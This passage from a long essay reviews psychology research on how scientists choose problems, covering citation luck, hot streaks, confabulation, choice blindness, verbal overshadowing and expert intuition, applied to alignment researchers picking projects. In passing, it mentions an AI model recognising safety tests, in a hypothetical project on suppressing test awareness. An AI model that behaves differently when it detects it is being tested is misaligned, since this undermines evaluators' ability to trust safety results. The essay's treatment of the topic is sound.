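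People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Later, if they believed an event had occurred, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. Hamming may likewise be misremembering when he says zone melting looked great to him. The computer time he gave Bill Pfann is better evidence, because he gave it before anyone knew how the idea would turn out.

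FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of a public record of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 experiments and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found a pooled effect of only 0.12. The two failures may not be independent, because both also looked at symptoms of depression and reported their main result in nearly the same words.

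Chen and colleagues also repeated a 1977 study of how people judge the results of scientific experiments. According to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, they found a hindsight bias of 0.40 standard deviations. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings, so it is probably real even if its size is uncertain. The review also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect.

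### A lasting difference between scientists

The best evidence for Hamming comes from data on thousands of careers, most of them unremarkable. *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) studied 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of her papers, so if she wrote 50, the first and the last each had a 2% chance of being the most cited. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first published paper, while John Fenn won one for work he published late in his career, after Yale had forced him to retire.

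Random timing makes success look like luck, but luck alone didn't fit the data. If all papers drew their citations from the same pool, physicists would differ only in how many papers they wrote. In fact, some physicists' papers consistently got more citations than others'. Sinatra and colleagues therefore used this model:

impact = *Q* × *p*

Here *p* is drawn at random for each paper, from a distribution that is the same for everyone. *Q* belongs to the scientist and stays the same throughout her career. Suppose two physicists write 100 papers each, and each has a highest *p* of 25. If the first has a *Q* of 1.2 and the second a *Q* of 10, the first's best paper will get 30 citations and the second's will get 250.

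Sinatra and colleagues estimated a physicist's *Q* by averaging the logarithms of her papers' citation counts, which keeps one famous paper from dominating. They then compared the first and second halves of 823 careers and found that *Q* changed no more than expected by chance in 95.1% of them. Ranking physicists by *Q* also identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) found in *Success and luck in creative careers* that the model also fits careers in film, music and books.

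Luck still explains most of the difference between papers. On a logarithmic scale, Sinatra and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.93 for *p* and 0.21 for *Q*, so *Q* accounts for about 18% of the variation between papers (0.21/(0.93 + 0.21)). But luck averages out over a long career. With these variances, *Q* would account for about 53% of the differences between researchers' averages if each had written five papers, and about 92% if each had written fifty. Hamming was therefore probably right that some scientists succeed too consistently for luck to explain it, at least if citations are a fair measure of success.

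### Is *Q* taste?

Sinatra and colleagues describe *p* as the potential of the project a scientist happens to pick, and *Q* as her ability to turn it into successful work. Taken literally, this means the best physicists choose problems no better than anyone else and succeed because of what they do afterwards. That would support Hamming's view of luck but undermine the idea that great scientists have great taste.

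The data don't support that conclusion. Suppose that a physicist always picks projects with twice the usual potential and is average in every other way. Each of her papers has an impact of *Q* × 2*p*, which equals 2*Q* × *p*. Someone with only her citation counts would conclude that she chose at random and had twice the usual *Q*. Sinatra and colleagues found no correlation between *Q* and *p*, but they calculated *p* by dividing each paper's impact by its author's *Q*, so a lasting talent for choosing problems would be counted as part of *Q*.

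*Q* could also come from careful experiments, clear writing or a well-equipped laboratory. Sinatra and colleagues did not know how far it depends on a scientist's education or institution, and they noted that the mathematics would be the same if it did. But they found that leaving out any one collaborator made little difference. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* warns against reading *Q* as a person's ability or quality. The physicists studied were also people who had stayed in research. The results held up in broader samples, but the data lacked young scientists who had left academia early.

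Reputation could produce a similar pattern. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, simulated equally talented scientists who copy citations from earlier papers and are more likely to copy one if its author already has many citations. Each run had 1,000 scientists with 25 papers each. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had written three or more of the 25 most cited papers, which pure luck would produce about 0.2% of the time. Simkin also argued that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated one of the curves for the pure-luck model. With his correction, their model still fitted better than the pure-luck model, but by much less.

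All the papers in Simkin's simulation appear at the start, so he didn't test what happens as a scientist becomes famous. Sinatra and colleagues found that the papers physicists published after their biggest hit weren't cited more than the ones they published before it, which suggests that reputation isn't the main cause. Simkin's objection that citations are a poor measure of scientific achievement is harder to answer. Only 45 of 97 recent Nobel laureates were among the 6,000 most cited scientists, and Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, wasn't among the top 100,000.

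Random timing also raises doubt about whether taste improves with practice. If it does, as Olah and Nanda think, a scientist's later papers should tend to be better. But *All downhill from the PhD* (2020) found that the average citation impact of long-term US researchers' papers declines steadily over their careers. Taste might still improve while other changes, such as having less time for research, reduce impact. However, *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found random timing in a broad population of scientists but not among American-style tenure-line faculty, whose incentives change when they get a permanent post.

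### Hot streaks

A scientist's best papers also tend to come close together. Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, proposed that people have a usual level of impact and a higher one during a "hot streak". The most cited paper can come at any time, but the next most cited is likely to be near it. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) found such streaks in another large set of publications. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found them among Nobel laureates, and the clustering disappeared when the laureates' papers were put in random order.

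A fixed gift for choosing problems wouldn't explain why a streak begins or ends. In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that the start of a streak was most strongly linked to trying different kinds of work and then concentrating on one. Neither step was closely linked to a streak by itself. They tested several other explanations and still found this pattern.

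Perhaps successful scientists try several problems, see which one gives results, and then commit to it. This would take the judgment to recognise a good result, but less foresight than picking the right problem at the start. If so, the interpretability researcher might do better to spend a month on each of her projects before giving either a year. But success could also cause the concentration. A scientist who happens on a productive problem has good reason to stay with it, and her earlier work can then look in hindsight like a deliberate search.

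### How much a good record is worth

Now suppose the 10,000 researchers are not equally good. For 1,000 of them, each problem has a 30% chance of a hit, while for the other 9,000 the chance is the usual 10%. About 163 of the better researchers and 77 of the others will have three or more hits out of five. Someone with such a record therefore has about a 68% chance of being one of the better researchers, compared with 10% for someone picked at random. If researchers do differ in skill, a good record is still some evidence of skill, though survivorship bias makes it weaker evidence than it seems.

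This works only if we know about the failures, and scientists seldom publish the projects they abandoned. If a researcher with three hits had tried fifteen problems rather than five, her record would be unremarkable, because about 18% of the ordinary researchers would do at least as well with fifteen attempts.

A complete record still wouldn't show whether she was better at choosing problems or at solving them. Even if her students did well on problems she chose for them, they might have succeeded because of her help or the laboratory's equipment.

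## Can researchers tell why they chose a problem?

A researcher's record doesn't show how she picks her problems. A funder might ask her, but her answer helps only if she knows why she chose them. Psychologists have found many cases in which people confabulate, sincerely giving a false reason for a choice.

### Stockings, detergent and a power saw

The most famous case comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what they presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have influenced them, nearly everyone denied it.

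In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Across eight such questions, memorising a related pair doubled the share of students who gave the expected answer (Tide, for the detergent) from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said Tide, students almost never mentioned the word pairs. They said that it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. These answers may have been partly true, since some students would have said Tide anyway. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that the causes they had introduced may often have been less important than the ones people named.

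People also cited influences that had no effect. Some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched in quiet. Other students read a harrowing passage from a John Updike novel. Of those whose version described a baby's messy crib, 86% said the description had increased the emotional impact, but students whose version left it out reported just as much impact.

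In the Updike study, students who hadn't read the passage about the crib predicted almost the same effect that its readers claimed to have felt. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour with general theories about what usually causes what, which an outsider could apply just as well. On this view, their explanations are correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

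The interpretability researcher said at lunch that her backtracking pattern looked too regular to be noise. That is a plausible reason for a scientist to give, so she might give it even if she mainly wanted to work with the person in the next office. People can therefore confabulate when they describe their taste, as they can when they write theories of impact.

Nisbett and Wilson did not claim that people are always wrong about themselves. They picked situations in which they expected people to make mistakes, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly.

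### Defending the wrong photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face from each. After some choices, the experimenter handed people the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected.

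People noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. They detected at most 26%, even counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. They did no better when the two faces were less alike.

Most people then explained why they preferred the face they had turned down. Some mentioned features that only this face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched found the explanations for switched and unswitched photographs equally confident, detailed and emotional. A funder therefore can't expect to recognise a confabulated reason by how it sounds. But the similarity doesn't show that ordinary explanations are false, because true and false explanations can sound alike.

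Later experiments found the same effect, but its size varied. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) repeated the study with 80 people in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, and participants detected 27.5% of the switches. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), 60 people detected 34% of switches between neutral faces but only 18% between sad ones. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018), people had to identify a person and eventually detected 61% of the switches. The false choice can also last. In a memory test in *From change blindness to choice blindness*, people often remembered the switched picture as the one they had chosen.

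Some people may notice the switch but be too polite to mention it. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found in three experiments that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that people's pupils widened after a switch whether or not the person reported it, and concluded that people usually detect the switch but hesitate to say so. Johansson had told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment ruled this out.

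Wider pupils show that the eyes and brain responded to the switch, but the person may not have consciously known about it. Still, if Grassi and colleagues are right, people gave many of the false explanations to go along with the experimenter. A researcher may similarly go along with a funder who describes her project in his own terms and asks whether that is why she chose it.

### What people can report

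In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can accurately report what they were paying attention to if they are asked while they still remember it, but have to guess about anything they never attended to. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated the rule they were following before placing each card. Their placements matched the stated rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

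Many of the questions that Nisbett and Wilson discuss can't be answered from memory. Researchers discovered the effect of position by adding up the choices of dozens of shoppers. One shopper might remember that she looked at the stockings from left to right and liked the last pair best, but she wouldn't know whether she would have liked the same pair on the left, because she never saw it there. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection, that sceptics confuse knowing about a decision process with knowing what caused it.

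A more patient interviewer may help people remember how they made a choice. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment with 30 students and switched three photographs for each. After two of the switches, the interviewer showed the student the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. After the other, he left the photograph face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student recall the moment of choice. He asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next, and how they knew they had decided, but never why they had chosen the photograph.

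When the students turned the photograph over, they detected the switch 80% of the time, compared with 33% without the long interview. They also gave much fuller descriptions. Some had compared the faces feature by feature, while others had imagined saying hello to each woman.

The experiment was small, with about 25 guided interviews, and the interviewer knew which photographs he had switched. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the recordings to make sure he hadn't suggested anything about the faces. A more basic problem is that noticing a switch shows that a student remembers the face, not that she knows why she preferred it. Petitmengin and colleagues argue that the students' good memory also makes their descriptions credible. That is reasonable for the steps a student consciously went through, but she could describe them all correctly and still miss an influence such as position.

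A researcher takes weeks to choose a project and often discusses it with other people. By Ericsson and Simon's account, she should be able to report the considerations she consciously weighed, especially if she writes them down at the time. If a funder asks her a year later, her answer will probably include some guesswork. Her colleague might learn more by asking that same week what she was thinking when she first saw the plots. She might remember comparing them with an earlier result, or picturing herself presenting them at a conference.

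### Reasons that people want to believe

The stockings study shows that people can misjudge their reasons even when they have nothing to gain. The review *Self-Knowledge* separates mistakes of this kind from those that come from what people want to believe. Petitmengin and colleagues give the example of Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

Motivated reasoning is usually subtle. Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational, and accept it only if they can find a case that would convince a neutral observer. But what they want affects which memories they search and which evidence they question. In one of her experiments, women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than other women by an article linking caffeine to a disease that affects women. Men, who had nothing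 to fear from the disease, showed no such difference.

A researcher can favor the project she wants without misjudging any argument she checks. Suppose she has five arguments for the backtracking project and five for the testing project, and two on each side have a serious flaw that she would find if she checked. She wants the backtracking project, so she checks only the arguments for the testing project and throws out two. That leaves five arguments for backtracking and three for testing. If she had checked all ten, she would have had three on each side.

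Alignment researchers have many motives that could do this. The backtracking researcher may enjoy making her plots, and she may have spent two years learning a method that would be worth less if her field turned to something else. Work on an unexplained pattern could also make her better known than repairing a safety test would. A researcher at an AI company gets a salary, and perhaps shares, from an employer that gains when its models pass their tests or when alignment work also improves its products. Researchers at nonprofits can have a financial motive too, since donors may give more if the danger looks serious.

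Some of these motives are also good reasons. If the researcher will work harder on a project she enjoys and already has the skills for it, she can say so, and a funder can take it into account. She misleads the funder, and perhaps herself, only if she claims the project is what the field most needs when her reason for choosing it is that she would enjoy it.

A researcher is probably not the best person to notice when her stated reasons for choosing a problem are weak. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber (2011), in *Why Do Humans Reason?*, argued that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. On their account, people are lazy when they produce reasons. They look for reasons that support their own side and stop at the first that seems good enough, because a listener will object if it isn't. They are more demanding when they judge other people's reasons.

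Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this with a version of the photograph trick. People solved reasoning problems and wrote an argument for each answer. Later they assessed arguments that supposedly came from somebody else, but one was their own. More than half of those who didn't recognise their argument rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it when it was wrong.

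This is a reason for the researcher to show her arguments to other people even if she has already examined them. Their criticism is less useful if they want what she wants. Interpretability researchers who have spent years on similar methods may be quick to find a weak step in each other's experiments but slow to question whether the methods are worth using. Someone who works on a rival approach is more likely to raise that question, though he has motives of his own.

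### False as history, sound as argument

Suppose a second researcher takes the testing project. His former supervisor offered him a place on her team, in the city where his partner lives, and he accepted before he knew much about the work. Two months later, he reads about Anthropic's test-awareness result for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and writes the same five-step theory of impact as the first researcher. By the end of the year, he sincerely tells people that he chose the project because models had learned to recognise safety tests.

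His e-mails show that this is false, because he had accepted the place before he read about the result. But his argument for the project doesn't rely on his reasons for choosing it. Where his partner lives doesn't affect whether researchers can suppress test awareness in later models, and a critic would have to check that with experiments rather than e-mails. The e-mails don't change how likely the five steps are to hold.

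Something similar may be true of Wei Dai's argument for working on overlooked problems. Dai believed the argument had guided him before he could state it, but he could be wrong about that. The reader who questioned its assumption about leaders didn't need to know whether Dai was right, because his objection applied either way.

The true cause of the choice still matters for some purposes. If every attempt to suppress test awareness fails in later models, a researcher who took the testing project for its stated reason should want to leave it, but this researcher would also have to leave the city. A funder who knows about the job offer might therefore agree with him in advance on a result that would end the project. The funder should also ask what the written case leaves out, since a person who has already decided has little reason to look for objections or a better project. Ten other projects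 may have equally good arguments. If so, the theory of impact supports this project but doesn't show why anyone should prefer it.

The second researcher could write that he took the job for personal reasons and worked out the case for it later. Luke Muehlhauser was similarly open about his table on animal consciousness. The researcher's funder would still have everything needed to assess the five steps.

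The backtracking researcher's hunch is harder to judge separately from its cause, because "this feels important" contains no steps for a critic to test. Her excitement is evidence about the plots if she is responding to something in them, but only about her if she is responding to the chance to use software she has already written. She may not know which it is, and the photograph experiments suggest that she would sound equally sure either way.

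Researchers often make up their theories of impact after choosing a problem, as defenders of taste sometimes point out. Finding this out weakens a written argument less than finding out that a bare hunch came from something other than the problem. Critics can still test the argument's steps, but they have nothing to test in the hunch unless the researcher's earlier hunches have a record of turning out well.

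## Does having to explain a judgment make it worse?

When a funder asks the backtracking researcher for her reasons, she may confabulate, and the question could also change which project she prefers. In the early 1990s, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler argued that people often choose well by feel and worse after analyzing their reasons. If the same is true of research, a funder who demands a theory of impact may get a worse project.

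### Jams, courses and posters

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate brands of strawberry jam. Some of the students first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each one. Wilson and Schooler then compared the ratings with those of taste experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Students who simply tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the experts. Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis* gives a correlation of 0.55, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be none. For students who wrote reasons, Culture Making's *Thinking too much about strawberry jam* gives a correlation of only 0.11.

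In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and researchers compared their choices with other students' evaluations of those courses. As in the first study, students who analysed their reasons made choices that matched the comparison less well. So did students who evaluated every feature of every course, which made the courses seem more alike. A funder's form that requires a score on each of a dozen criteria might make projects seem more alike in the same way.

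But a student who disagrees with the experts about jam isn't making a mistake if she enjoys the jam she picked. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore judged choices by how satisfied people were with them later. They showed 43 female students a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous posters, including one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half the students wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then chose a poster in private to take home.

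Of the students who hadn't analysed their reasons, 95% took a Monet or a Van Gogh, compared with 64% of those who had. An experimenter phoned about 25 days later to ask whether they had hung the poster, whether they planned to keep it and how much they liked it. On a scale combining the three answers, the students who had analysed their reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied. With so few students, the sizes of both effects are uncertain, and the true difference in the share who took a Monet or a Van Gogh could plausibly be from about 10 to 50 percentage points.

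Wilson and colleagues think the art posters were appealing in ways that are hard to put into words, while a poster of a funny cat is easy to praise. The students gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and then gave ratings that largely matched those reasons. The experimenter had told them they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, so they weren't trying to please a reader.

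The same thing could happen to the interpretability researcher. Suppose she gives the backtracking project 9 out of 10 for something in the plots that she can't describe, and 4 for everything she can describe. She gives the testing project 5 and 8. If she goes with her gut and puts 70% of the weight on what she can't describe, the backtracking project wins by 7.5 to 5.9. If writing a proposal leads her to reverse the weights, the testing project wins by 7.1 to 5.5, although she has learned nothing new about either one. The switch would make her judgment worse only if her original weights were about right. Wilson and colleagues assumed that people's usual weights are fairly good, which is more plausible for choosing posters than for choosing research projects.

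### Talking through a puzzle

Research also involves solving problems. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, studied insight problems, where people usually get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. In one example, a father dies in a car accident and his son is rushed to hospital, where the doctor gasps, "This child is my son!" People who assume the doctor is a man stay stuck until they realise she is the boy's mother.

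In the first experiment, 86 students worked on six such problems, and the experimenters interrupted them two minutes into each. Some students then wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem, while others did a crossword. The writers solved 35.6% of the problems and the crossword group solved 45.8%. In the second experiment, with 123 students, the figures were 37.3% and 47.5%. A third group, which worked without interruption, solved 51.2%, so the crossword hadn't helped.

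In the first experiment, the writers were already behind when the interruption came, having solved 15.3% of the problems compared with 21.7% in the crossword group. They knew they would have to describe their strategies, and Schooler and colleagues suggest that this knowledge affected how they worked. The early gap was small enough to be chance, but the second experiment had a similar one. Holden Karnofsky had a related worry about grant staff who think ahead to the public write-up.

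In the last two experiments, some students thought aloud as they worked. In the fourth experiment, which had 83 participants, the success rate on insight problems was 35 percentage points lower for those who thought aloud than for those who worked silently. On problems that can be solved with step-by-step logic, the difference was less than 2 points. But Schooler and colleagues used only three insight problems, chosen because performance had suffered most on them in the earlier experiments. The average harm across all insight problems is probably smaller.

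Some students also got a hint to try a different approach if they felt stuck. Among these students, thinking aloud reduced success on the logic problems too, by 29 points. Schooler and colleagues suspect that the hint made the students search their memories for something they had missed, and that talking disrupts this kind of search.

Lane and Schooler (2004), in *Skimming the surface*, tested a skill closer to research: noticing that a new case resembles an old one. People read 16 short stories and later tried to recall the ones analogous to new stories. Those who talked as they tried were more likely to recall stories similar only on the surface. A researcher who judges a new project by a half-remembered one could make the same mistake while explaining her judgment.

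### How the findings held up

The best-tested finding of this kind is about faces. In 1990, Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber. Those people picked him out of a line-up about 25% less often than people who had listed American states and their capitals. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this effect verbal overshadowing. A 2001 review of later studies found an effect of about 12%, but journals seemed to have favoured studies that found one.

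Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, using the original video and a plan fixed in advance. They then noticed that the plan had two steps in the wrong order. Participants described the robber straight after the video, then spent 20 minutes on a crossword before the line-up. In the original study, participants did the other task first and went straight from the description to the line-up. Before analysing any results, the organisers decided to run the experiment again in the correct order, and 22 laboratories did so.

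People who described the robber were 4% less likely to pick him out when the order was reversed by mistake, and 16% less likely when the order was correct. So the effect is real but depends heavily on timing. Describing a face may do the most harm just before a person has to recognise it, or a description from a 20-minute-old memory may be less accurate and so mislead them more.

The robber was always in the line-up, but people were allowed to say he wasn't there. Someone who has just struggled to describe a face may become more cautious about picking anyone. The laboratories would also have needed line-ups without the robber to distinguish caution from poorer memory. If caution is the cause, describing the face would prevent some false accusations as well as some correct identifications.

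The evidence on insight problems is weaker. Later experimenters who asked people to think aloud while solving three well-known insight problems found no sign of verbal overshadowing. In another experiment, people who thought aloud were behind halfway through the time allowed and for a while afterwards, but thinking aloud did not clearly reduce the number of problems they solved in the end. A delay of a few minutes would hardly matter to a researcher who has several weeks to choose a project.

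In 2004, the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made a bolder claim, which has held up worst. He proposed that people make complex choices better after doing something else for a few minutes than after deliberating, because their unconscious minds work on the choice. *On making the right choice* (Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 399 students under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable. The students saw 12 facts about each of four cars or apartments, one of which had the most good features. Each student made one choice after deliberating and another after three minutes of word puzzles. The puzzles gave no advantage. Nieuwenstein and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments and found that only small ones had reported an advantage.

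*A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (2015) likewise found no significant benefit for medical decisions by expert or novice clinicians. But Replication Index's *Unconscious Thought Theory in Decline* (2022) reported that researchers were citing the idea more and more, even though they were publishing less on it.

These failures don't contradict the jam and poster studies, because nobody in Nieuwenstein's experiment had to give reasons. They do undermine the common argument for choosing by intuition because the unconscious mind can handle more information. A researcher who sleeps on her two projects may benefit from the rest, but she has little reason to think her unconscious mind will compare them better than conscious thought would.

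### When explaining helps

Ericsson and Simon expected a person who thinks aloud to perform as well as she would in silence, because she only says what is already going through her mind. If someone asks for her reasons, she has to look for information she might otherwise have ignored, which can change what she does. Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled many experiments in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011). On average, thinking aloud made almost no difference to performance, but people who had to explain themselves did better than those who worked silently.

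The harm that Schooler and colleagues found from thinking aloud is therefore unusual, though an average over many tasks could hide harm in a few. Explaining can help because it makes people do work they would otherwise skip. Schooler and colleagues mention an experiment in which people chose better between gambles when they had to talk, apparently because they multiplied each prize by its probability. An 80% chance of $40 is worth $32 on average and a 30% chance of $100 is worth $30, but the larger prize may feel more attractive to someone who doesn't do the calculation.

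Explaining also helps people learn. Michelene Chi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994), had school pupils read a text about blood circulation. Pupils who explained each sentence to themselves understood the subject better than pupils who read the text twice. A pupil who tries to say why the heart has two sides soon notices if she doesn't know.

The backtracking researcher might have a similar experience. She starts to write that the pattern appears just before a model changes its approach, and realises that she has only looked at those moments. She checks 200 places where the model carried on as before, and finds the pattern in 120 of them. The pattern may still mean something, but it is weak evidence that a model is about to backtrack. She might have spent months on the project before noticing this if nobody had asked her to write about it.

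### Novices, experts and people in between

Expertise may protect people from the harm. In the poster study, Wilson and colleagues compared students who had taken more art courses with those who had taken fewer. Giving reasons reduced later satisfaction by 0.75 on the standardised scale among students who had taken fewer courses, but by only 0.16 among those who had taken more. This difference could be due to chance, since course information was available for only 35 students. Wilson and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs, so whichever reasons come to mind tend to support their first reaction.

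In *The Misremembrance of Wines Past* (1996), Joseph Melcher and Schooler asked people to taste a wine and later recognise it among others. Some people described the wine in between. Describing it made recognition worse for people who drank wine regularly but had no training, and didn't affect novices or trained experts in this way. They explained this by proposing that regular drinkers had learned to taste differences but not to describe them, while novices had little skill to lose and experts had learned a vocabulary that matched what they tasted.

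Many alignment researchers may be like the regular wine drinkers. An interpretability researcher can look at thousands of plots in a few years and become good at spotting odd ones, but her field is too young to have settled names for what she sees. If so, having to explain her judgments may make them worse now, but less so once those names exist. One remedy is to develop the vocabulary, for example by collecting examples of a pattern and agreeing with colleagues on a name for it. That requires researchers to talk more about what they see, even if their first descriptions are poor.

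### Who will hear the reasons

Unlike the students in the poster study, who wrote for nobody, a grant applicant writes for someone who may turn her down. Schooler and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment in which people predicted other people's personalities. Those who believed they were publicly accountable for their predictions thought in more complex ways and predicted more accurately.

Having to justify a judgment doesn't always improve it. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that people think most self-critically when they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it, don't know what their audience thinks, and expect to be judged on how they decided rather than on how things turn out. People who know the audience's view tend to move towards it. Those already committed to a choice put their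 effort into defending it, and people judged on outcomes may persist with a failing course.

A grant applicant usually knows what the funder wants to support and has chosen her project by the time she writes the proposal. Asking her for a theory of impact is therefore likely to produce a defence of the project. A colleague who asks how she is choosing before she has chosen, and doesn't reveal his own preference, is more likely to improve her decision. Karnofsky questioned his staff only after they had recommended a grant, but they knew the questions were coming, which may have made them more careful from the start.

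### From posters to research projects

Some scientists seem to think without words. Karlsson's *When is it better to think without words?* describes how the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, working on infinite series for his thesis, pictured a ribbon that was thicker where the important terms might be, and something like equations, too blurred to read. Einstein said that he rarely thought in words and might try to express a thought in words afterwards. Both men eventually wrote out their results for others, so their reports are a reason to let a researcher study her plots for a while before she has to explain them.

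Choosing a research project also differs from choosing a poster. Wilson and colleagues accept that giving reasons does no harm when the features that are easy to state are also the ones that matter, as with a can opener. Much of what makes a project good is easy to state, including how long it will take, who else is working on it and what a negative result would show. The look of a plot is harder to put into words, as with a painting. In the poster study, a choice was good if the student liked the poster she had taken home, but a researcher can love a project that turns out to be worthless.

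Wilson and colleagues think the students regretted their choices because their original tastes returned once they had stopped thinking about their reasons. The students had to choose within minutes, but a researcher has weeks to recover from any damage. She can write out her reasons, leave them for a fortnight and look at both projects again. Repeating the analysis may not be enough, though. When Wilson and a colleague had people analyse their reasons on four separate occasions, their attitudes changed about as much as after a single occasion.

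None of these experiments followed scientists choosing real projects, so the size of the harm in research is unknown. But a researcher can easily protect herself by scoring both projects before she writes anything. If she later prefers the testing project, she can ask what changed her mind. Finding the pattern in 120 places where the model didn't backtrack would be a good reason to switch. If the only reason she can find is that the testing project was easier to write about, she should give her first scores more weight.

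## When is unexplained judgment reliable, and does alignment research qualify?

A researcher who goes by her first scores is trusting her intuition about projects, so she needs to know whether that intuition is likely to be right. The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman had long taken opposite views of expert intuition. Klein studied experts whose quick judgments worked, while Kahneman studied people whose intuitions misled them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they wrote that they had expected to disagree on many issues but agreed most of the time. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

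### Firefighters and forecasters

Klein studied fire crew commanders, who have no time to compare many plans. They usually thought of only one plan, though he had expected them to compare two. A commander pictured carrying it out, and if he saw a problem, he adjusted the plan or turned to the next one that came to mind. Commanders could work this way because they had fought or imagined many fires over more than ten years.

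In the 1950s, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, using field tests and an interview. He felt sure he could tell how well each would do in combat. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later called this feeling the illusion of validity.

Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as a kind of recognition. Something in the situation brings back what the expert has learned, much as a child recognises a dog without knowing how. They think this skill can develop only under two conditions:

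- The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what happens next.
- The person has had enough practice to learn those cues, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander who misreads the sign soon finds out. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than the experts. Distant political events can depend on chance. For example, if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody can specify.

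A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but she can learn which bets pay off on average.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century doctor often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His hunches kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

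The doctor could not tell by introspection that his intuition was worthless. Kahneman and Klein explain that people feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is poor. They therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's chance to learn from it, rather than by how sure the person feels.

### When a formula does better

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared simple statistical formulas with people, mostly clinical psychologists, at predicting outcomes such as academic success and reoffending. The formulas used only some of the information the psychologists had, but they were more accurate in almost every case. A 2000 review of 136 studies found a less consistent advantage for formulas. They did better in 63 studies, people did better in 8, and neither did better in the other 65.

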